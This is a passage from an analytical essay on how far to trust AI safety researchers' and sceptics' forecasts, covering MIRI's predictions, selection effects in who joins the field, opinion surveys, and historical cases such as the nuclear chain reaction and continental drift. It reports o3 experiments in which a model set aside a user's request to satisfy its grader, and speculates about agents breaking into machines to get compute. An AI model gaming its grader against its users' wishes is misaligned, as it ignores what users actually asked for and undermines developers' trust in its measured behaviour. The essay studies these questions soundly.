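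Current language models rarely make this kind of mistake. Someone who asks a model for help moving her mother out of a house doesn't have to specify that her mother should survive. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they once did. He acknowledged that they had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values, but he thought they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit measure of what people value, which developers could consult and build into a machine. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett pointed out that anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

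Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. MIRI's 2017 agenda supports them. It said that a system that can work out the intended goals "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them", and gave the analogy of people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but still use contraceptives.

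Another reply from MIRI's side was that a short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would say this solves part of the alignment problem. A critic answered that the stranger would be slower than the AI and know too little about its situation, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI. But even perfect advice helps only if the AI has a reason to follow it.

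Both sides can quote MIRI's old texts because those texts described two difficulties, specifying the right aims and getting a system to pursue them. Barnett is right that specifying the aims has turned out easier than expected, at least up to the standard of an ordinary person's judgement. The disagreement continues partly because some people use "human values" to mean the answers people would give if asked, while others mean what people would want after ideal reflection. GPT-4 could supply the former but not necessarily the latter.

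One of the institute's expectations was clearly wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early, before it could match people at science in general. This mattered for alignment because they had assumed such systems would arrive too late to help with it.

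The o3 experiments support MIRI on the second difficulty. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but other information showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model understood the request and set it aside to satisfy the grader. But this version of o3 had no safety training, and the models people actually use generally do what their users mean. The senator can therefore conclude that understanding people's wishes is not enough to make an AI act on them, but not that getting it to do so is nearly impossible.

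### The sceptics' predictions

Sceptics have made fewer specific predictions, so their record may look better than it is. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, criticised what he called the "Scary Idea", that advanced AI without a provably safe design would almost certainly be disastrous. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, wrote that he hadn't found a clear logical argument for it anywhere (the Singularity Institute, or SIAI, was MIRI's earlier name). *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post, quotes his prediction that a formal version of the argument would support neither the Scary Idea nor "complacency" about the danger. That prediction has held up, since nobody has produced an argument that settles the matter, but it was a safe one that anyone with moderate views would have made.

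Other sceptics predicted that AI would remain a tool. In 2012 Karnofsky argued that safety theorists had neglected the possibility of AI that works like a route planner, which calculates the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He later took the risk much more seriously. In a 2025 survey, Field found that many machine learning researchers still hold a version of the tool view.

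Whether this prediction has failed depends on what "tool" means. If it means a system that gives answers and leaves the acting to people, the prediction was wrong about what companies would build, since they now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Safety theorists deserve some credit for expecting people to want systems that act, but there were also ordinary business reasons to expect that customers would pay for such systems.

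The evidence on whether models are tools is mixed, if "tool" means a system with no aims beyond the task it is given. The late version of o3 often followed its grader against the wishes of its users and developers, which a tool would not do. But Højmark and colleagues treat this as a tendency in particular settings, not as something a model either has or lacks. The same model might try to satisfy its users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Such a model would not closely match either the tool that sceptics had in mind or the single-minded agent that Omohundro described.

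On a more optimistic view, developers can largely choose what aims a system learns. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) advises, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." The o3 results show why this may not be enough. Graders sometimes reward bad actions by mistake, and even a perfect grader would give the same score to a model that shares its developers' aims and to one that aims only for a high score. Optimists can fairly answer that most released models behave well, but both kinds of model would behave well while being graded.

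In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that AI systems may have aims that conflict with people's but doubts that they will seize power. He expects them to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade, because they could gain more from cooperating with existing institutions than from overthrowing them. No AI system can yet own property or hold a job in its own right, so nobody can test this prediction. Barnett's position shows that someone can accept the safety theorists' predictions about misaligned aims and still reject their conclusion about catastrophe.

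### Does foreseeing a problem mean knowing the solution?

An engineer can be right that a dam will leak without knowing how to build one that won't, because she needs to find only one weak point to predict a leak but has to deal with all of them to prevent every leak. Similarly, MIRI's researchers were among the first to see that a powerful system might pursue the wrong aims, but Flare and the institute's early AI designs contributed nothing obvious to the systems people use today.

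Still, someone who understands why a problem arises can often tell which remedies will fail. The usual remedy for a model that learns the wrong lesson is to train it on cases where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail if the model seeks its grader's approval, because the model will learn what the grader wants in the new cases too. Google's small training run was a remedy that reduced the visible signs of a problem more than the problem itself.

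A record of correct warnings is a good reason to listen when a safety researcher says a company's proposed fix would only hide a model's misbehaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the researcher's own plan would work.

### Predictions that would separate the two sides

We will learn more from the next few years than from the last few only if the two sides make different predictions. During the dispute over human values, one participant suggested imagining that by 2029 someone had built a robot that could clean a room well, respect ordinary moral norms and let people switch it off. This would be a poor test, because both sides could predict the robot's success. Yudkowsky expects the worst problems only in much more capable systems.

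More usefully, Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seeking will increase in future models. They expect this because companies are using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation. The prediction has no date or number, but both would be easy to add. For example, each side could give the probability that, by the end of 2028, outside testers will find the grader's influence growing during at least three of the next five large training runs they examine.

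The same testers could repeat the measurement after safety training. Someone who thinks sensible rewards are enough should expect the grader's influence to be small by then, perhaps under 10 percentage points, and to stay small as models improve, while someone who thinks training mostly teaches models to please their graders should expect it to remain large or to return in situations unlike those in training. The testers would need access to unreleased versions of the models, and tests that the models don't recognise.

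A third question could compare Omohundro's prediction with Barnett's. Testers could give AI agents long tasks in a simulated economy, where they could buy extra computing power or break into someone else's machines to get it. More capable agents should break in more often if Omohundro is right, unless developers specifically train them not to, and pay more often if Barnett is right. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a special precaution against break-ins, or Omohundro's defenders could explain away either result.

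## Who enters AI safety work, who stays away, and what that does to opinion

Safety researchers have studied the danger more than anyone else, and they are also the most worried about it. But many were worried before they began studying it, while people who found the case weak went on to do something else. To the extent that this happened, the agreement among those who stayed reflects who joined the field and is weak evidence about the danger. A senator who can't choose between insiders by their forecasting records therefore has less reason to side with the safety researchers than if studying the danger had made them worried.

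### Dropping out along the way

The economist Philip Trammell describes how this can happen in his essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on LessWrong. Someone hears a surprising claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and listens to a first round of arguments. How strong the arguments seem to her depends partly on their merit and partly on chance. If they don't impress her, she stops listening. Otherwise she raises her objections, hears the replies and decides again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because those the earlier arguments didn't persuade left before hearing the later ones.

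Long arguments with many plausible steps are especially prone to this selection effect. Suppose a case has five steps, and 80% of people would accept each one regardless of what they thought of the others. If everyone heard the whole case, only 33% would accept all five steps. But people who reject a step leave, so only 41% hear the fifth, and 80% of them are convinced. Believers can then truthfully say that most people who heard the whole case agree with it, and that most people accept whichever step a particular critic rejects.

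The commenter Raemon replied that critics of AI risk did engage with the arguments, but badly. Raemon was wary at first, because a clever person can make a false case sound convincing, but was persuaded over four years, partly by reading critics such as Hanson and finding that they missed the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter was strong enough to limit how much anyone can learn from arguments. Raemon's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a busy professor who thinks a claim is silly will probably write a careless reply whether or not the claim is silly.

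The filter doesn't have to mislead the people who pass through it. Someone who happened to hear the best arguments first will hear weaker ones later and may become less sure. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations between the research group AI Impacts and four researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". All four found the traditional arguments for the danger relatively unconvincing. AI Impacts deliberately talked to optimists, so the conversations show that the field includes such people but not how common they are.

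### How much selection alone could do

A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose thousands of able people consider the case for AI risk for the first time. Their estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of them put the risk between 1.2% and 19%. Only those whose estimates exceed 20% think the danger pressing enough to make a career of reducing it.

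In log-odds, 5% is −2.94 and 20% is −1.39. The cut-off is therefore 1.04 standard deviations above the centre, and about 15% of people enter the field. On a bell curve, the people above that point are on average 1.556 standard deviations above the centre, so the average of those who enter is

−2.94 + 1.5 × 1.556 = −0.61,

which corresponds to a risk of about 35%. Those who stay out average about 3.4%. People in the field now put the risk ten times as high as people outside it, though nobody has learned anything since the first look.

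Trusting the people who stayed out would not correct for this, because they are a filtered group too. Their average is 3.4% because the most worried 15% are missing from it. The average first impression was 5%, which matches neither group's average. Machine learning researchers are filtered in the same way whenever a worried one leaves to work on safety. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates. AI companies probably lose people at both ends, since people who think AI is mostly hype and people who think building it is unforgivable both have little reason to apply.

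Now suppose the case for danger were strong enough to double the average first estimate, from 5% to 10%.

| Average first estimate | Share who enter | Average of those who enter | Average of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 29% | 39% | 5.1% |

About twice as many people would enter, but the average opinion in the field would hardly change. The senator could therefore learn more by finding out what share of able people are worried after a first look than by asking safety researchers how worried they are. She can't estimate that share by counting safety researchers, because their number also depends on how many jobs funders will support.

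The model covers people's opinions only up to the point when they enter the field, but they keep thinking about the risk afterwards. If first impressions are partly luck, as Trammell assumes, further study should correct some of the resulting error. Suppose that this error makes up half of the variance in first impressions. People who entered with an average estimate of 35% would then fall to about 14% as they corrected it. So selection on its own implies that safety researchers should become less worried with experience. If they don't, either they have found real evidence of danger, or their colleagues' influence keeps their estimates up, or those who became less worried have left.

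### The arguments are filtered too

A newcomer who ignores people's opinions and weighs only their arguments is still affected by who enters the field, because the available arguments depend on who looks for them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that a small and intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against it. Sempere takes the danger seriously, putting it at around 10%, but he objects to estimates of 70 or 80%.

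He quotes a colleague from Samotsvety, his forecasting team, who compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so apologists have a reply to every common objection, and their opponents often don't know that the reply exists. A fair-minded newcomer will think the apologists are winning. Similarly, someone whose first reaction is that the risk from AI is below one in a million probably won't spend years as a dissenter in the field. His objections will stay crude, though they might have become formidable if he had worked on them for as long as the other side worked on its arguments.

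If there are 20 good considerations on each side, full-time researchers might have found 16 of theirs while part-time critics have found only four. A newcomer would then see four times as many good arguments on the researchers' side, only because that side had put in more hours. AI companies have the money and an obvious motive to fund the search for the missing arguments, but a confident denial may serve them as well as a careful rebuttal and costs much less.

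Sempere also describes enthusiasts who notice that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case for AI risk, and conclude that they could convert each one in a separate conversation. They may be right, but each newcomer would be raising a single objection with someone who has answered it many times. Sempere would rather collect all the evidence on both sides and weigh it together.

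The first arguments people hear may also affect who stays in a movement. The writer 1a3orn, quoted by Noosphere89, compares some movements to email scams whose absurd stories put off everyone except people gullible enough to pay. If a movement's opening arguments are bad, careful readers leave early, so its later arguments get fewer good objections. This can happen even if everyone in the movement is honest.

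The case may still be right. Sempere's colleague adds that defenders of evolution, who were right, compiled similar collections of replies to creationists. He suggests checking whether better informed people tend to end up on one side. That is a sensible test, but Trammell's filter can produce the same pattern. Sempere recognizes that his own essay has the problem too, since he spent a few days on it and the AI safety community could easily spend weeks on a reply.

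### Money, standing and friends

A researcher at an AI company may have a high salary and shares that would be worth much less if governments stopped the company from building AI. This gives the researcher an incentive to believe that building it is safe enough. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the problem is serious, and anyone who proved the problem easy would put colleagues out of work. But a safety researcher who mainly wanted money could usually earn more by building AI.

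Everyone has incentives, so anyone can cite them to dismiss an opinion they dislike. The senator should use incentives only to judge how surprising a statement is. It is surprising, for example, when a safety researcher says the danger is slight, or when an engineer who owns shares in his company says it should stop.

Social pressure is harder to trace than money. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects that local leaders treat high estimates as a sign of rationality. Many of the best-informed people also live there, so some newcomers may have learned something from them. But Sempere points out that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether true or false.

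Sempere had seen this at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people where he was involved. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran the camp until 2019. He quotes one of CFAR's co-founders, who had since left, as saying that CFAR's workshops had a usually hidden thread of "luring people into being scared about AI risk". An ESPR instructor told him that the camp had tried to fix such problems after it separated from CFAR. These are a few people's accounts of a few organisations, and Sempere doesn't expect them to generalise.

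Pressure can also affect which methods people trust. Some forecasters break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, which tends to give lower estimates. Soares has argued that this method is biased. Sempere would give some weight to that argument and some to the possibility that catastrophe really requires several things to go wrong. But he felt his circle expected him to treat the matter as settled.

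Machine learning researchers also face social pressures. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that engineers and scientists mostly don't want to think about ethics at work, and do so only as far as others reward them for it or punish them for avoiding it. If so, a researcher's silence about catastrophe may show only that colleagues don't discuss it.

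People can join a cause before they believe in it. The sociologist Ziad Munson studied how American anti-abortion activists first got involved. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness*, he found that 23% of them had supported abortion rights when they attended their first event, and another 20% had been undecided. Munson thought relationships and a feeling of belonging drew them in. Some safety researchers may likewise have taken a job because it was interesting or their friends worked there, and become worried later. Selection can't explain their concern, but their friends could have changed their minds without giving them any evidence.

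### Philosophers of religion

Lewis suggested that most philosophers of religion believe in God because believers are more likely to take up the subject. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. Lewis's explanation could account for this gap, but the specialists also know the arguments best, so the arguments for God could instead be better than most philosophers realise.

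De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% gave a religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for choosing the subject, and 33% gave philosophical interest. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views, and all of these were Christians. Some atheists also had personal reasons. One professor had lost her faith as a student, partly because of a philosophy course, and had been trying ever since to understand what had happened to her.

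De Cruz found changes of belief in both directions. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers, and of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Without these changes there would have been 86 theists instead of 85, so the theists' majority seems to come from who entered the subject and hardly at all from what they learned there.

The same figures can easily mislead, because far more people started as believers than as nonbelievers. About a third of the nonbelievers had once believed, while only 13% of the theists had once been nonbelievers, which could make philosophy seem to destroy faith. Grouping people by their original belief makes philosophy seem to create faith instead. Of the 32 who started as nonbelievers, 11 (34%) became theists, while 12 of the 86 who started as believers (14%) lost their faith. A senator who hears that many safety researchers used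 to be sceptics should therefore ask how many sceptics looked at the case and stayed sceptical.

De Cruz relied on people's memories, and some people may have changed their beliefs before they studied any philosophy. She also couldn't count people who had left the subject. But her results fit selection much better than they fit the idea that specialists discover that God exists.

But atheists can't simply appeal to the rest of the profession. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the PhilPapers results, argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts if anyone is, and that selection has also shaped the wider profession. If philosophy in general puts believers off, the 11.6% is too low, like the 3.4% in the model.

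Comparing safety researchers to philosophers of religion is unfair to the researchers in one respect. Many philosophers of religion grew up with their beliefs, and a person's upbringing is no evidence of whether God exists. Few safety researchers grew up believing in an AI catastrophe. Most of them became worried because an argument convinced them, and a good argument is more likely to convince people than a bad one.

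### Insiders who changed their minds

Some of the best-known people who worry about AI did not start out worried. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he said he no longer believed this, left Google so he could speak freely about the danger, and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after ChatGPT came out. He had known the arguments for years, and later wrote that he had found it hard to take them seriously because he wanted to feel good about his research.

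Self-interest is a poor explanation for why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, because doing so put their own achievements in question. Trammell's filter doesn't explain it either. They had become leaders of their field by building neural networks, and the committee that gave them and LeCun the Turing Award did not choose them for their views on catastrophe. Of those three, two became much more worried and none became much less worried. If each man who changed his mind had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of both becoming more worried would have been one in four. This is weak evidence, especially since the two men know each other well, but it is free of the selection that affects safety researchers.

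Karnofsky's case is less clear. In 2012 he was a prominent critic of Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2016 he announced that he had come to see AI risk as much more important. He had criticised the idea publicly, so changing his mind risked some embarrassment. But he also said he had become more impressed by the effective altruism community, where concern about AI was common, so social influence may have played a part. He later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. These ties are a reason for caution about his current opinions, but they don't explain his change of mind in 2016, when Anthropic did not yet exist.

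These examples still don't show that learning about AI generally makes people more worried. Newspapers are much more likely to report that a famous researcher thinks his life's work may kill everyone than that an unknown safety researcher has decided the danger is slight and left the field. To use changes of mind as evidence, we would have to choose a group beforehand and count the changes in both directions.

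Familiarity with the arguments may also cause concern, though selection could equally explain the weak link Field found between familiarity and concern. But selection doesn't make a field wrong. People who think cancer is a terrible disease are more likely to become oncologists, and they are right about cancer. Anyone can check cancer death rates, though, whereas a senator who trusts safety researchers about superintelligence has to rely more on their agreement.

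### Telling selection from learning

Recent surveys show that audiences and guest lists can be strongly selected for concern about AI. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

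The audience's high starting point is more striking than the six percentage points that Soares's talk added. In 2023, AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% in reply to a similar question, 34 points below where the audience started. Some of that gap may come from the assumption that companies go unimpeded, or from the progress of AI since 2023, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

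Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. We would expect this pattern if the newcomers were learning something the experts already knew, but also if Soares is simply a persuasive speaker, since people are easiest to persuade when they hear a case for the first time. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they lost interest because the talk didn't convince them, Trammell's filter operated within a single evening, and Kestin and Soares overstated the talk's effect.

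Before the talk, the experts in the audience were about as worried as the newcomers. This similarity could mask an effect of familiarity, because newcomers would probably attend such a talk only if the subject already worried them, while experts might attend out of professional interest.

Surveys of the field's leaders have the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related work gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so people in the field don't all hold the same opinion. But the lowest answer equalled the median that machine learning researchers gave in 2023 for the risk from AI. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for a shared outlook, and had sent them essays arguing for it before polling them. An organiser accepted that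 an event about existential risk selects for people with such views, but thought that many guests had formed their opinions before reading the essays.

The 2022 forecasting tournament was more mixed, but selection may have affected it too. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates could reflect their different social circles.

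A randomised experiment, larger and longer than Field's reading test, would be more informative than another survey. Organisers could randomly assign volunteers to hear Soares, an equally well-prepared sceptic, or a lecture on something else, then ask them all for their estimates again six months later. If Soares raised estimates by six points and the sceptic lowered them by six, the result would mostly show that a good talk can move opinion in either direction.

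Fellowships could study how working in the field changes people's opinions by asking every applicant to estimate the risk from AI before selection, then asking again each year, including rejected applicants and fellows who later quit. Applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed out should be very similar, so if their opinions diverge, the likely cause is what happened to them afterwards. The cause could still be friendship rather than evidence, as it was for Munson's activists, so the fellowships should also ask both groups to predict how new models will behave. If the fellows become more worried and also better at these predictions, they have probably learned something real.

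Funders could also pay for the opposing case by offering two years' salary to capable people who read the arguments and left the subject, so that they could develop their objections, whatever they concluded. The sceptics in the 2023 debate came closest to this. They hardly changed their estimates, which suggests that leaving the subject early was not the only reason for their doubts. But the organisers had chosen them because they were sceptical. A typical sceptic also spent only the equivalent of two working weeks on the debate, while some people on the other side have spent 20 years on their case.

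## Young fields whose insiders were right, and ones whose insiders were wrong

Nobody can yet check whether insiders are right about an AI catastrophe. Scientists once argued just as hard about atomic energy, continental drift and gene splicing, and those arguments are largely over, so we can look up who was right. But we can't use famous cases to estimate how often insiders in a young field turn out to be right.

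### Choosing the cases

People remember disputes in which somebody was spectacularly wrong. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who thinks fears about AI are overblown can cite Herbert Simon in reply, a founder of AI research who expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967. Both stories are true, and a determined reader can find a story like these to support almost any conclusion.

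Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 strange ideas and are right about 990 of them. If historians write about eight of the ten mistakes and four of the correct dismissals, someone who reads all 12 stories will think that experts are wrong two-thirds of the time, when the real figure is 1%. In 1989, for example, most physicists doubted two chemists who claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. The physicists were right, but few people cite the case as a reason to defer to experts.

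Selection bias is stronger for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about one that came true. Every such warning whose date has passed is therefore a false alarm, and would be even if the people who gave it had been right to put the risk at 10%.

A handful of cases can still show how experts went wrong and whether an outsider could have noticed at the time. The second question is easy to misjudge, because a reader who knows the outcome will see clues that nobody could have recognised then.

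### Nuclear energy

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold enormous energy, but not how to release it on a useful scale. On September 11 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of doing so were moonshine. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available. Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and other leading physicists agreed with him. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short report in a New Zealand newspaper, leaves out Rutherford's qualification and presents his conclusion as something experiments had proved.

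The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and, by his own account, soon thought of a way round it. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another nucleus. Ten rounds of doubling would give about a thousand neutrons and 20 rounds about a million. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934.

On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes Szilard's patent as a good idea among mistakes. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed. One of his proposed reactions relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and another would have used up energy instead of releasing it. One reader objected that Szilard was no crank, since Rutherford had suggested paired neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein agrees that Szilard was clever, but thinks that physicists who ignored the patent at the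 time acted reasonably.

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium, which supplied what the idea of a chain reaction had lacked. In an interview for Web of Stories, a physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington soon afterwards recalls that the chain reaction now seemed obvious, except that nobody knew whether splitting uranium released extra neutrons. Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

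Within months, experimenters in New York and Paris found the extra neutrons. Fermi ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

An outsider in 1933 had no good way to tell that Szilard was right, because he had a hunch and no evidence. In 1939 she still couldn't have known the answer, but she could have seen that the physicists disagreed about something they could measure in a few weeks. She also didn't need to reject Fermi's estimate of 10%. A single forecast can't show that he was badly calibrated, and a 10% chance of such a powerful bomb was reason enough to fund the experiment.

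### Early AI

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made their forecasts in a 1957 lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. They attached no probabilities to these predictions. They said machines could already think, learn and create, and would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

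Their evidence was a short list of programs. One found proofs in logic, one learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one played decent checkers, and one designed small electric motors. They warned that such examples were "still very few". Four decades later, a professor wrote to Simon about the chess forecast, and Simon (1998) urged him to read the whole article to understand the reasons for the forecast.

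The chess forecast came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996. The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026, a far more important result, came 59 years late. The other two forecasts are harder to grade, because critics never agreed about computer music and "qualitative statements" could cover almost any theory.

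Simon and Newell weren't unusually bad forecasters for their field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Experts' dates were about as scattered as non-experts'.

The best-known dissenter was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *Alchemy and AI* in 1965. Its title compared AI to alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares would 60 years later for a different purpose. Dreyfus argued that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He thought people understand ambiguous sentences by drawing on context and unconscious skills that nobody could write down as rules. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examine his record in *AI prediction case study 2*. He had no background in computing,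 but he was right that the optimism of the 1960s would fade. He was less reliable on details, and in 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat him.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He reported that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead for each side has to consider more than two trillion (35⁸) lines of play. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on larger ones. AI researchers disputed his findings in a televised debate, but British funding for most of their work soon ended.

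An outsider could have doubted the forecasts even in 1957, because they were about large, untidy problems and the programs solved small, tidy ones. By 1967 the deadline for a computer to become world chess champion had passed, and anyone could see that the champion was still human.

The critics were right about the pace of AI for decades, but partly wrong about what computers could ever do. Language models can now handle the ambiguous sentences that Dreyfus thought would defeat computers. They learned to do this from enormous quantities of text rather than from hand-written rules, so his case against such rules has held up better than his doubts about machines. Someone who deferred to Dreyfus in 1970 would have been well informed for about 40 years, but would have been misled after that if they never revisited the question.

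### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, told geologists that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and that the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists who thought the continents had never moved explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk.

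Most geologists in the English-speaking world rejected continental drift, often with scorn. At a 1926 symposium in New York, one of them repeated a colleague's remark that accepting it would mean forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again. They had a strong argument, because Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also trusted faulty measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year, when it actually moves a couple of centimetres.

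Jeffreys was right about the forces, but he refuted only Wegener's explanation of why the continents moved. Arthur Holmes, a leading British geologist, suggested around 1930 that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents, which is close to the modern view. Alexander du Toit in South Africa gathered more evidence of the movement from rocks in the Southern Hemisphere. Both were insiders, so an outsider who listened only to the majority would have missed their informed dissent.

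The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor, which hardly anyone had studied in Wegener's time. If the sea floor spreads from underwater ridges, molten rock should rise there, cool, and record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Since the field has reversed many times, the magnetic stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Geophysicists proposed this test in 1963, and by 1966 a survey ship had recorded an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern in the South Pacific. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener's first lecture.

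An outsider in 1926 could not have known that Wegener was right about continental drift, but she could have noticed that his critics attacked his explanation of what moved the continents more successfully than his evidence that they had moved. She could also have learned that the rival theory of sunken land bridges had a serious problem, because continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and should not sink into it. This would have justified more doubt than most experts expressed, though not belief in drift.

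### Two calculations about bombs

During the Second World War, the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if this released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is hard to tell how seriously they took this. Several produced persuasive arguments that it couldn't happen, and Fermi took joking bets on it before the first test, in July 1945. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the air had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

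Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report in 1946, though Wellerstein isn't sure the physicists used exactly the same argument before the test. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it, and hot air loses energy quickly by giving off radiation. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of only about 1.6, at a temperature far higher than any bomb they were considering could produce in the air. They admitted that a more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility and recommended further work.

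The main dissent came from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. Before an underwater test in 1946, he wrote that an outsider would find the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He worried mostly that people would turn against science if they learned how weak the argument was.

The physicists were right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that the oceans could be ignited only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and only by a bomb that released as much energy as 20 million megatons of TNT.

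An outsider in 1945 had no way to check any of this, because the work was secret and everyone qualified to judge it worked for the project. The survival of the planet wasn't much of a check either, since nobody would have been around to observe the alternative. She could reasonably have trusted the physics, which was among the best tested in science, but should have worried about a mistake in applying it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about all such arguments in 2010:

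*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(sound) × *P*(catastrophe if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose the argument implies a risk of one in a billion if it is sound, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the chance of a mistake.

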